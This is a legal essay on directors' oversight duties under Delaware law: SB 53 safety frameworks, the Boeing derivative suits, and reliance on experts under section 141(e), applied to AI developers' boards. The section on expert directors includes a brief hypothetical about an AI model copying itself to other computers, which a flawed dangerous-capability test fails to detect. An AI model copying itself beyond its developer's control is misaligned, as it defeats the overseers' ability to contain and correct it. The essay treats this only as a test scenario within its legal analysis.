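Releasing a model a month early to beat a rival looks much like the trade between risk and return that Chandler left to directors. His reasoning does not fit a catastrophe perfectly, because Citigroup's stockholders bore much of the risk and would have shared in the profits, whereas the victims of an attack carried out with an AI model might gain nothing from its release. But the oversight duty protects the company, and harm to outsiders matters mainly through its effect on the company. The developer might owe the victims damages for negligence. If every negligent accident counted as a violation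 of positive law, though, little would remain of the distinction between legal compliance and business risk. Stockholders who cannot point to a violated statute would have to persuade a judge that theirs was Glasscock's extreme case, and nobody has yet done so.

The second step follows from the text of SB 53, but its effect depends on what the developer has promised. If a developer's framework rules out releasing any model above a certain level of biological skill until outside experts have tested its safeguards, releasing such a model before the tests breaks the law. A developer that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" probably would not break the law by skipping the tests.

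Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, but a company's own promises can still become legally binding. Judges treated the standard Clovis chose for measuring its drug's success, and the order TransUnion negotiated and later allegedly violated, as legally binding. A more serious problem is that SB 53 makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to promise less. SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing the subjects a framework must cover and forbidding misleading statements about compliance, but it sets no minimum level of safety.

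Developers can also change their frameworks, provided they publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A board that expects to miss a commitment can therefore weaken it before releasing a model, and the decision to release is then again a matter of business risk. Publishing the change might embarrass the company, but embarrassment does not make directors liable. A framework constrains a company most when the company discovers a breach only after it has happened, or when managers ignore the framework without telling anyone.

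The third step is well established, but only for violations serious enough to suggest bad faith. Publishing a report two days late would be minor, like TransUnion's dispute over font sizes. The stockholder must also connect the violation to a loss, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The large losses would come from lawsuits, lost customers or a forced shutdown after a disaster.

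Suppose the developer releases its model without the promised tests, and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon. The company pays $3 billion to settle the victims' claims. The directors would argue, citing SolarWinds and B. Riley, that outsiders committed the crime. But SolarWinds had broken no law, and the stockholder in B. Riley complained of fraud at another company. Here the developer itself committed the violation, by skipping tests meant to prevent this kind of misuse. The stockholder would still have to show that the tests would probably have led to better safeguards. If the developer had kept every promise and the terrorists had still used the model to make the weapon, the directors would be in a position much closer to that of SolarWinds's board, and they should win.

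The statute may matter most to directors who know about a breach in advance. Under *Massey*, directors who knowingly approve a release that violates the framework are disloyal to the company even if the release makes it richer. A board therefore can't treat the $1 million penalty as the price of releasing a model on time, even if a month's delay would cost far more.

A statute could also help directors. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin, warns companies using AI that regulation is too fragmented to give boards a baseline for judging whether they have done enough. SB 53 gives the boards of large developers at least a list of things to check. After *Marchand*, though, managers' compliance with such a list does not prove that the board tried to inform itself.

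All of this depends on SB 53 staying in force. When Newsom signed the law, he referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and as of December 2026 Congress has still not passed one. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requested a proposal for Congress to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must follow SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

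If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal safety standard, the argument would work at least as well, because that standard would also be positive law. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, stockholders would have to rely mainly on the EU's AI Act. Strine's point that Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business is not obviously limited to American law, but Massey's violations were all of American law.

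## Boeing sued before and after it built a safety committee

Federal rules govern how Boeing designs and builds aircraft, so its stockholders did not face the obstacle that had stopped SolarWinds stockholders. They first sued the directors after two crashes killed 346 people. Morgan Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, let the suit proceed in 2021, and the directors settled. After the crashes, Boeing set up a board committee for aircraft safety. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing plane in flight. Stockholders sued the directors again, and Zurn dismissed that suit in August 2026.

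### The 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On each flight, a faulty signal from a single sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Stockholders obtained board records and brought both kinds of oversight claim. Zurn's ruling of September 2021 followed *Marchand* closely. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no rule required managers to report on it, so they raised it when they saw fit and passed on mostly good news. The directors pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the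 plane. Zurn answered, much as Strine had answered Blue Bell's directors, that a company can satisfy its regulator without its board learning anything about safety.

The records also contained evidence of what the directors knew. According to the complaint, they did not ask managers for information about the first crash and received none for a week. They first held a call about it more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. They later discussed an investigation of their own but postponed it until the regulators had finished theirs. After the second crash, a director, Arthur Collins, sent an email proposing that the board devote a meeting to quality, so the board had probably not been discussing safety regularly.

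Public statements by David Calhoun, the lead director and later chief executive, did the most damage to the directors' defense. He told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first crash, had considered grounding the plane then, and had recommended grounding it after the second. The complaint alleged that none of this was true. Zurn inferred that the directors knew what they should have done, because one of them was publicly claiming they had done it. She also accepted that the first crash was a red flag and that the board had treated it largely as a public relations problem.

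Zurn let the claim proceed against the directors but not the officers. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had seen only a "partial record", without the complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks. The parties signed a settlement that November, so she never had to decide what a full record would show.

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the suit. The D&O Diary called it one of the largest derivative suit settlements ever. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) placed the ruling in a series of recent decisions against directors after corporate disasters.

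### The Aerospace Safety Committee

In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, and a safety organisation within the company that would report to the committee and to the chief engineer. At least three directors would have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and different people would serve as chief executive and chair. Boeing had already promised reforms to the Justice Department in January 2021, when it agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation in exchange for deferred prosecution over its dealings with the FAA.

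Zurn described the new arrangements in detail in her 2026 opinion. The committee oversaw the safety of Boeing's products from design to delivery and maintenance. All its members had extensive expertise in engineering, manufacturing, aerospace, aviation or safety. It met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks, although the numbering of the court exhibits suggests that only about 15 of those meetings came before the door plug blew off. The committee received four kinds of report:

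- **Risk register reports** tracked hazards such as incomplete records and debris left inside aircraft, along with the efforts to reduce them.
- **In-service safety reports** covered recent incidents and their causes. They were meant to reach directors within 24 hours of Boeing learning of a significant event, or as soon as practicable after that.
- **Implementation reports** covered the progress of Boeing's safety management system, including Speak Up, a channel through which employees could raise concerns.
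- **Special attention reports** covered matters that needed the committee's attention, such as how often workers had to repair earlier mistakes.

The full board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety each time. Its audit committee monitored compliance with FAA rules and the Justice Department agreement, and received a yearly report on the main compliance risks. Boeing now had everything Zurn had found missing in 2021, so the second group of stockholders could not claim that it had no reporting system.

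### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX that had just climbed to 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and opened it. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug, but did not put the bolts back. They made no record of removing the bolts, nobody did a quality inspection, and Boeing delivered the plane.

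The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week. Some members had planned to join a factory inspection that took place on 18 January. This response was much faster than the board's optional call after the Lion Air crash.

Regulators were still harsh on Boeing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In March 2024 it finished a special audit that identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, including failures by Boeing and Spirit to meet quality-control requirements. The NTSB's final report, in June 2025, attributed the accident to a series of production mistakes symptomatic of "systemic nonconformance issues". The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. A federal judge rejected the resulting plea deal, saying it was unclear what Boeing had done to breach the agreement.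 Boeing and the department then reached a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay another $444.5 million to the families of those killed in 2018 and 2019.

The audit is strong evidence about conditions in the factories but much weaker about the directors, who could not have ignored its findings before the accident because the FAA had not made them yet. The stockholders had to find evidence of warnings in the papers the board received earlier.

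### Why seven topics produced no red flag

The plaintiffs were three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma. They had obtained many records under section 220 before suing, but according to *Boeing Wins Discovery Stay In Chancery Derivative Suit* (Montgomery, 2025), the court refused to let them demand more while the directors' motion to dismiss was pending. The plaintiffs used 95 pages of their complaint to recite reports and presentations from about three years of board and committee meetings. They described "dozens" of red flags, which Zurn sorted into seven topics.

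| Topic | What directors heard | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Boeing had many new, inexperienced workers after the pandemic and was struggling to recruit | Business risk |
| Supplier defects | Spirit was delivering faulty fuselages, and Boeing was setting up about 12 repair stations | Business risk |
| Repairs and work done out of sequence | Repairs of earlier mistakes had increased by 2.4% since 2022, and supply problems were delaying work | Business risk |
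| Debris in aircraft | Levels were above Boeing's own control line | No link to the blowout |
| Tools and parts | Workers had installed unapproved parts, and audits had found weak control of tools | No link to the blowout |
| Interference and retaliation | Staff who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf alleged retaliation | No link to the blowout |
| Recordkeeping | Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete, and the FAA had sent formal notices | Managers were working on the first problem, and the complaint did not show that directors knew what the notices concerned |

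The first three topics come closest to what happened in Renton, where inexperienced workers opened the plug to repair a supplier's mistake. But hiring, suppliers and repairs are ordinary manufacturing problems, and Zurn thought that reports about them might only show that the system was working. The next three topics concerned compliance more directly, but none of them explained the missing bolts, and the funds could say only that such problems make aircraft less safe in general.

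Recordkeeping was different because the FAA requires manufacturing records and the workers in Renton had failed to make one. One of the two recordkeeping problems the funds raised concerned "stamping", in which an employee certifies that a task is complete and meets requirements. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 placed stamping in a high-priority category of risk. Managers had looked for the causes, introduced training and simplified instructions, yet the 2023 report said that noncompliance had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that the efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". It attributed much of the problem to employees' confusion.

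Zurn called this "an ongoing risk that management was working up and iteratively addressing", not persistent lawbreaking that needed the board to step in. That fits the *TransUnion* ruling, under which a failed attempt to comply is not bad faith. It is less clear how long this reasoning would protect directors if the attempts kept failing. A director who reads for a third year that training has not worked has more reason to doubt the next training programme than one who reads it for the first time.

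The other problem concerned removal records, which show when someone has taken a part off an aircraft and put it back. This was the kind of record missing in Renton. Yim, Cohen and Weiden's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* mistakenly describes these as records about removing data from public registries. The 2022 and 2023 compliance reports disclosed that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. Later, the rejected plea deal stated that since 2019 the FAA had taken numerous actions related to Boeing's policy on removals. The funds cited the reports and the plea deal together to argue that the board had known about the problem.

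Zurn refused to draw that inference. The reports did not identify the subject of the FAA's notices, and language from a 2024 plea deal could not show what directors had understood in 2022 or 2023. This is correct under *Stone*, which requires actual knowledge. It is still the least comfortable part of the decision, because one might expect a committee of aviation and engineering experts to ask why the regulator was writing to the company. Directors who asked may have learned about the removal records, while failing to ask was at most careless, unless they were deliberately avoiding the answer. The complaint did not establish which of these happened.

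Zurn mentioned the committee's expertise only when describing how Boeing oversaw safety. In *Clovis*, Slights had used the directors' expertise against them, inferring from it that they understood the slides they saw. The two approaches can be reconciled because Clovis's slides showed the unconfirmed response rates, which expertise would help a director understand. Boeing's reports left out the subject of the notices, so even an expert director could not have learned it from them.

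Zurn also worried about what the funds' argument would do to boards that ask for a lot of information. Treating almost every update as a red flag would turn Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". At most, she wrote, the funds had found "yellow flags", which were either general business risks or problems reported along with what managers were doing about them.

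Her concern is reasonable. If a candid report could later make directors liable, managers and lawyers would have a motive to keep bad news out of board papers, and Boeing would gradually return to its 2018 arrangements. But whether a particular report required action does not depend on how many the board received.

### Production targets and the remaining claims

The funds also argued that the board had knowingly approved production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modelled this claim on *Massey*, though Zurn thought they pressed it "half-heartedly". Massey's mining practices had allegedly broken the law, but the funds did not allege that Boeing's production targets did, so the business judgment rule protected the decision about how many planes to build each month.

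The board papers also showed that managers had postponed production targets. In April 2022 they expected 737 MAX production to reach 38 a month by the end of that year. By December they had moved the date to mid-2023, and that month they told the board that staffing, quality, suppliers and the state of the factories all threatened the rate. Production had stopped three times during 2022. In April 2023 managers warned about suppliers again, but judged that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk".

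Larkin, Bookout and Bannon write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety, which goes a little further than this evidence. The opinion shows managers postponing production increases, sometimes because a defect or a regulator's order left them little choice. Delays alone don't show that the company had become more cautious. Still, a board that accepts repeated delays does not look like one that insists on output regardless of the law.

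The funds also argued that the directors could not judge the suit impartially because, in a related case in Virginia, a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims that the directors misled investors about safety. Zurn answered that misleading investors about oversight and failing to oversee are different wrongs, and that the federal judge's order did not explain what he or she thought the directors had known. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that a separate investor suit could not continue as a class action in its current form, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

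The board kept control of every claim because the funds had not shown that a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn therefore dismissed the claim against 13 officers without deciding whether any of them had ignored a warning. She also dismissed a claim to recover bonuses, which the funds conceded depended on their other claims.

### What the reforms changed

The two suits come close to a natural experiment because they involved the same company, judge and general subject. In 2021 the lack of a safety committee, regular safety reports and a place for safety on the board's agenda supported the claim that the board had no reporting system. By 2024 Boeing had all three, and the resulting records helped defeat the red-flag claim as well. The reforms very probably changed the legal result.

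The two Boeing cases also differed in other ways. The first involved 346 deaths and a director whose public account of the board's conduct was allegedly false. In the second, nobody died and the safety committee met the day after the accident. Yim and colleagues include the minor injuries among the facts that distinguish the second case from those in which stockholders have done better. The severity of the harm is not formally part of the test for bad faith, but a judge may find it easier to believe that directors made a good-faith effort when the accident was less severe.

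The rulings cannot show whether the reforms made Boeing's aircraft safer. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the crashes involved software design, while the blowout involved a manufacturing fault. A committee might have improved one without affecting the other. The pandemic had also cost Boeing many experienced workers, and we cannot observe how the company would have fared through it without a safety committee.

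The board's own papers are better evidence on this question than either decision. They show that stamping errors did not fall between 2021 and 2023 and that repairs of earlier mistakes rose slightly. The committee was hearing about real problems but had not yet solved them. Those problems might have been worse without the committee, but two lawsuits and a few internal figures are not enough to tell.

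### Lawyers' readings and the chance of an appeal

Most of the published commentary comes from law firms that advise or defend companies, and they welcomed the decision. Debevoise called it a "practical roadmap" for boards and one of the most detailed accounts a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight. Wachtell Lipton (2026) described a documented good-faith effort as a "bulwark" against liability. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's defence lawyers, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, stressed the value of records showing how a company investigated and followed up on each risk. In *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), Skadden called the timing particularly significant because other states have been telling companies that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

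Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance to expand directors' liability. It attributed to the stockholders the theory that a company that fails, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer consequences. The theory has some merit, because Boeing's directors could not claim that nobody had told them aircraft safety needed their attention. But the crashes had alerted them to safety in general and to a piece of software, not to bolts, and their response was also their best evidence of good faith. Zurn applied the ordinary standard, so an earlier disaster may help show what directors knew, but it does not lower the standard for proving bad faith.

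Yim and colleagues think Zurn took a narrower view of oversight liability than McCormick had in *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. McCormick accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. She also held that the bank's directors might have acted in bad faith by taking a year and a half to end an unlawful practice, even though they had not ignored it. They had allegedly used the time to plan how to replace the revenue.

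Boeing's stamping problem lasted at least as long, but the funds had no comparable evidence that the directors tolerated it for money, which is a good reason for the different result. McCormick's other point is harder to set aside, because Zurn mostly considered the warnings topic by topic. Taken together, they described new workers redoing suppliers' work and a company that had trouble keeping accurate records of what its workers had done, which is close to how the bolts went missing. The combined warnings might still not prove that the directors consciously ignored a danger, since managers were reporting efforts to deal with each part of it, but a judge who followed McCormick's method would at least have had to consider whether they did.

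The Delaware Supreme Court could address the difference if the funds appealed. Zurn, who now sits on that court, would presumably not hear the case. A losing party normally has 30 days after a final judgment to appeal. In August 2026, AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the funds could appeal, and no appeal has come to light since.

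## Good-faith reliance on experts under section 141(e)

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers, employees, board committees or chosen experts. An AI developer's directors who cannot judge a model's dangers themselves depend on researchers and outside testers as heavily as Boeing's directors depended on managers for information about its factories. In an oversight case, the defence adds less protection than its wording suggests, because a director who honestly relied on a report has usually not acted in bad faith to begin with.

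### The wording of the statute

Delaware first protected directors' reliance on reports in 1943. The protection originally covered reports by the company's officials, independent certified accountants and appraisers, as Uebler explains in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010). A 1987 amendment extended it to experts of every kind, including lawyers.

The statute protects directors, including those who sit on board committees. It does not name officers, who have also owed the oversight duty since *McDonald's*. A head of safety who relied on a faulty test could not invoke section 141(e), but could still argue that honest reliance shows good faith. A chief executive who is also a director is protected when voting at a board meeting, but probably not when ordering a release as an officer. The statute does not protect controlling stockholders either. In 1968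 the Court of Chancery refused to let a parent company use it to defend the terms of its merger with a subsidiary.

Directors may rely on the company's records and on "information, opinions, reports or statements" from officers, employees, board committees or "any other person". On the natural reading, the conditions about competence and careful selection apply only to that other person. A director can therefore rely in good faith on the company's own safety team without first checking its expertise. To rely on an outside testing firm, the director must reasonably believe that the subject is within the firm's competence, and the company must have chosen the firm with reasonable care. The stricter test for outsiders is odd because they are usually more independent, although the board already has power over whom the company employs.

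The statute does not define good faith. In *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Alexandros Rokas takes the meaning from other Delaware rulings, in which bad faith requires conscious disregard of one's duties or clearly egregious behaviour. A director who merely should have known that the advice was wrong can still have relied on it in good faith. Delaware law, unlike Australian law, does not require directors to inquire independently into an expert's report.

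"Reasonably believes" requires that the director actually think the matter is within the expert's field and have sensible grounds for thinking so. The belief must concern the expert's competence in the particular subject, not their general reputation. In *Valeant*, a 2007 case about executive bonuses, the judge said that a law firm had no expertise in whether the amounts were fair. Similarly, a laboratory that is excellent at measuring how well models write code may have no expertise in growing viruses.

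The expert must have been "selected with reasonable care by or on behalf of the corporation", so managers can choose the expert and directors need not interview anyone. A director who meets the statute's conditions is "fully protected", which means at least that he or she owes no damages. Judges and lawyers disagree about whether the phrase means more.

### Six ways to defeat reliance

An early appeal in the Disney severance dispute gives the leading account of how the defence fails. Disney had consulted Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay, before it hired Michael Ovitz as president. After Ovitz left, Crystal told a reporter that nobody had added up the cost of dismissing him early, "and I wish we had". The stockholders treated this as an admission that the board had not informed itself.

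Chief Justice Veasey disagreed in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). Because the complaint itself said that the directors had relied on an expert, the Delaware Supreme Court presumed that the reliance was proper, and Crystal's hindsight did not rebut that presumption. To defeat it, a stockholder would have to plead specific facts, and Veasey gave six examples of what those facts might show.

| What the facts would show | Example at an AI developer |
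|---|---|
| The directors did not in fact rely on the expert | The board approved a release on Monday and received the tester's report on Thursday |
| They did not rely in good faith | They cited a favourable report after an engineer had shown them that its main test was broken |
| They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence | They accepted a computer security firm's view on whether the model could help someone make a virus |
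| Nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame | They hired a friend's firm without asking whether it had ever tested a model |
| They missed something so obvious that this was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said | No director asked whether the firm had tested the version that the company was about to release |
| The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud | They paid $20 million for a one-page letter of approval that the firm wrote before doing any tests |

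Veasey was describing claims for breach of the duty of care, and several of his examples involve only carelessness, so they are of limited use in an oversight suit. If a stockholder proves that the directors hired the friend's firm without checking it, the directors lose the reliance defence. But the exculpation clause still protects them from damages for carelessness, and the stockholder still has to prove bad faith. The engineer's demonstration is much more dangerous to the directors because it shows that they knew the report was worthless.

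The presumption also depends on how the stockholder drafts the complaint. Uebler notes that if the stockholder does not allege that experts advised the board, the directors may have to introduce evidence of their reliance at trial. But this omission does not always help the stockholder much, because the expert's report will often be among the company records that count as part of the complaint.

### Reliance at Trans Union and Disney

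Fifteen years before *Brehm*, directors argued in court that they had relied on their officers, and lost. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman of Trans Union, asked its board to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes about an agreement he had not read. The directors approved the sale without any documents in front of them.

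In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected each source of reliance the directors put forward. Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report, because he was "basically uninformed" about the document he was describing. Donald Romans, the finance chief, had told the board that $55 was within a fair range, but he had studied only whether a buyer could finance a purchase out of the company's own cash flow, not what Trans Union was worth. A lawyer had reportedly advised that the law did not require an outside valuation. The court agreed, but the advice did not help the directors because they had no adequate valuation of any kind.

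The court said that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors could have relied on the opinion of the chairman, Van Gorkom, about the price if he had reached it on a sound basis, but a few questions would have shown that he had not. He had suggested the $55 figure to Pritzker himself, using calculations about financing a purchase, and senior managers widely thought the offer too low. Nobody asked Romans how he had arrived at his range or requested a copy of his study.

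The court found the directors grossly negligent. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care. Directors' insurance premiums rose sharply, and the legislature responded by allowing exculpation clauses. The official commentary on the 1987 amendment to section 141(e) refers to "written or oral advice", so a spoken briefing can now qualify, but the speaker still has to know something about the subject.

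Disney's directors won when their case went to trial. The compensation committee had met for an hour in September 1995 to discuss Ovitz's contract and other business, without Crystal present. He had worked on the figures in August with two members, Irwin Russell and Raymond Watson, who relayed his conclusions to the committee. The other two, the actor Sidney Poitier and the newspaper publisher Ignacio Lozano, had not taken part in those discussions or seen everything Crystal wrote.

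The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2006 that Poitier and Lozano could rely on Crystal anyway. An expert does not have to appear in person, and Crystal was available by telephone. The committee reasonably believed that pay was within his competence, and his analysis had no flaw serious enough to make them question it. The rest of the board could rely on the committee's approval. The court admitted that the paperwork fell far short of best practice, but thought a narrower reading of section 141(e) would defeat the statute's purpose.

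The two cases differ in the work behind the advice. Crystal, Russell and Watson had valued Ovitz's stock options under several assumptions, whereas nobody had valued Trans Union. Some Disney directors received their information second-hand, but it was based on real analysis. An AI developer's board may therefore rely on a committee chair's summary of a 200-page test report, as long as the chair understands the report and the tests took place.

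The *Disney* court counted Crystal's earlier work on the company's pay contracts as a sign that Disney had chosen him carefully. This part of its reasoning is less convincing, because repeat business gives an expert a reason to please the people who award the next contract, even though it also shows that the company knows the expert's work.

### A director who knew more than the adviser

In *Emerging Communications* (2004), a director's own expertise weakened his claim that he had relied on an expert. Jeffrey Prosser controlled a telephone company in the US Virgin Islands and bought out its other stockholders at $10.25 a share. A committee of directors negotiated the price, and its financial adviser, Houlihan, called it fair. The Court of Chancery valued the shares at $38.05.

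The opinion was by Jack Jacobs, who later wrote the 2006 *Disney* decision. He assessed the directors one by one. Most of them could plausibly say that they had voted for the deal because Houlihan approved of it, but Jacobs thought that argument "implausible" for Salvatore Muoio. Muoio had spent years as a securities analyst covering telecommunications and knew the industry at least as well as Houlihan did. He had told the committee's chairman that the committee might get as much as $20 a share, and he conceded that $10.25 was at the low end of fair value, but he voted for the deal without objecting.

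Muoio had to share liability for $27.80 a share, the difference between the price and the court's valuation. Two other directors, who were in London and Indonesia, had left nearly all the work to the committee's chairman. They paid nothing, because Jacobs found that they had been careless at most and the exculpation clause covered carelessness.

Not every expert director is in Muoio's position. Prosser stood on both sides of the deal, so Jacobs required each director who relied on the exculpation clause to show that he had only been careless. But in an oversight suit, the stockholder must prove bad faith. Muoio also had a motive, since he was on a $200,000 annual retainer from one of Prosser's companies and hoped for more work. Jacobs reluctantly inferred that Muoio had either put Prosser first or knowingly ignored his duty to the other stockholders. He based Muoio's liability on disloyalty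 or bad faith, not on the limits of section 141(e).

The case still matters to an AI developer that puts a machine-learning researcher on its board. Suppose a testing firm reports that a model cannot copy itself to other computers, and the researcher sees that the test would have missed the most likely method. A former banker on the same board may accept the report, but the researcher can't claim to have trusted it. Proving that the researcher noticed the flaw would be difficult without an email or a remark in the minutes.

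### What "fully protected" means

Veasey read "fully protected" in section 141(e) to mean "not held liable". That leaves two disputes, over which directors escape liability and over whether a protected director has still breached a duty.

The first concerns directors with a personal interest in a deal. In *Valeant*, the directors of ICN Pharmaceuticals awarded about $50 million in cash bonuses, including $3 million to one of them, Adam Jerney. He argued that he had relied on a pay consultant's report. The judge refused to treat this as a defence, because doing so would let hired experts replace the court in deciding whether a deal was fair. Jerney had to repay the whole bonus with interest, and owed further damages.

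Uebler, then a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, argues that this misreads the statute. Its text has no exception for interested directors, and he found no sign of one in its history. Limiting the statute to the duty of care also makes it nearly pointless, since exculpation clauses already remove damages for carelessness. He would protect an interested director who honestly and reasonably relied on an expert, if the unfair part of the deal came from the expert's advice. This condition answers some of the worry about directors who buy themselves a favourable opinion. But it doesn't fully answer the judge's point, because a director who profits from an expert's honest mistake would keep the money at the stockholders' expense. When Uebler wrote in 2010, no Delaware court had accepted the defence in a case about disloyalty.

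This makes little practical difference to directors in oversight cases, even though a defence confined to the duty of care would not cover a breach of loyalty. The judges who rejected the defence were dealing with directors who had gained from unfair deals, and a director can gain unfairly while believing an expert's advice. An outside director sued over poor oversight is liable only for bad faith, so if that director relied on a report in good faith, there is no breach for section 141(e) to excuse.

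The dispute over breach comes from a footnote in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Rural Metro Corporation Stockholders Litigation*, a March 2014 ruling on the sale of an ambulance company. The directors had settled before trial, but their bank, RBC, had not. Vice Chancellor Laster still had to decide whether the directors had breached their duties, because RBC was accused of helping them do so. He found that they had, and remarked that directors who reach an unreasonable result on expert advice may breach their duties and yet be "fully protected" against liability. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *RBC Capital Markets Opinion*, Laster set the bank's liability at about $75.8 million.

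Atkins (2014), a partner at Skadden, objected in *Reliance by Directors* that this protects directors' money but not their reputations. A conscientious director could choose a competent adviser, follow the advice and still have a judge declare a breach of duty. He proposed that judges test the transaction separately from the directors' conduct, so that they could block a bad deal without condemning honest directors. He acknowledged that if the directors have breached no duty, a dishonest adviser has no breach to assist, so the law would need another way to make the adviser pay. He also conceded that Rural Metro's directors had made mistakes.

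The footnote concerns sales of companies, where judges ask whether directors acted reasonably. The oversight duty has no such test, and directors who honestly trusted a safety report have not breached it even on Laster's reading. So a testing firm that deceived such a board could not be liable for helping the directors breach that duty. The company would have to sue the firm on another ground, such as breach of contract or fraud.

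### Reliance in an oversight case

Directors must rely on experts in good faith, and an oversight claim requires bad faith, so both usually depend on the same evidence. If TransUnion's directors had known that their lawyers were wrong, the legal advice would not have helped them. According to Rokas's CLS Blue Sky Blog article, a director might know that advice is wrong from their own expertise or from an employee's tip.

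The defence also does not answer a claim that the board had no reporting system, because directors can rely only on information they received. Blue Bell's directors could not have relied on the outside laboratory's listeria tests if, as the complaint alleged, the results never reached them. Nor could AmSouth's directors have relied on a consultant's report written after the fraud.

The Meta trial of July 2025 ended in a $190 million settlement, so McCormick never ruled on how far outside experts protect an oversight defendant. Stockholders had accused Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of letting the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company paid the FTC a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. In their defense, the directors and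 officers pointed out that the company had hired outside consultants to help it comply with the order.

Consultants help a director under section 141(e) only if their conclusions reached the board, covered the practices in dispute and did not contradict what the director already knew. Hiring consultants is weaker evidence of good faith than reading their conclusions, though it suggests that someone at the company was trying to comply. If the directors had known that Facebook was breaking the order, as the stockholders alleged, a consultant's approval would not have protected them, just as the small size of a fine did not help Massey's directors.

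An AI developer's board could face the same questions. Suppose its published safety framework promises outside tests for biological risk, and it hires a respected firm to do them. The firm tests only the model's answers in English and says so on the first page of its report. Directors who read that page know the findings cover only English. If the framework requires tests in every language the company supports, the directors can't rely on the firm's reputation to make up for the missing tests.

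### Experts with a stake in the answer

Suppose a chief executive has promised investors a spring release. She hires the testing firm, negotiates its fee and decides what it may examine. Section 141(e) permits this because it lets managers choose an expert on the company's behalf. Under *Brehm*, a careless choice defeats the directors' reliance on the expert only if they were responsible for that choice.

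The court in *Valeant* was less forgiving. It thought Jerney could not reasonably have relied on the pay consultants, partly because management had directed their hiring. Their report also concerned a different transaction and used inflated values, and the people approving the bonuses stood to receive them. Outside directors of an AI developer usually have less to gain from any one release, so a court would probably be slower to blame them for the chief executive's choice of expert. But it would matter a great deal if they knew she had dismissed an earlier firm for giving unwelcome results.

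Managers can also weaken an honest expert's advice by controlling what the expert sees. Prosser gave the latest financial projections to his own adviser and his lender, but not to the committee or to Houlihan. The committee members did not know this, and they escaped liability. An AI developer's directors would probably escape liability too if they did not know that a tester had received an older version of the model. A board can reduce the risk by asking the tester, without managers in the room, whether it got everything it requested.

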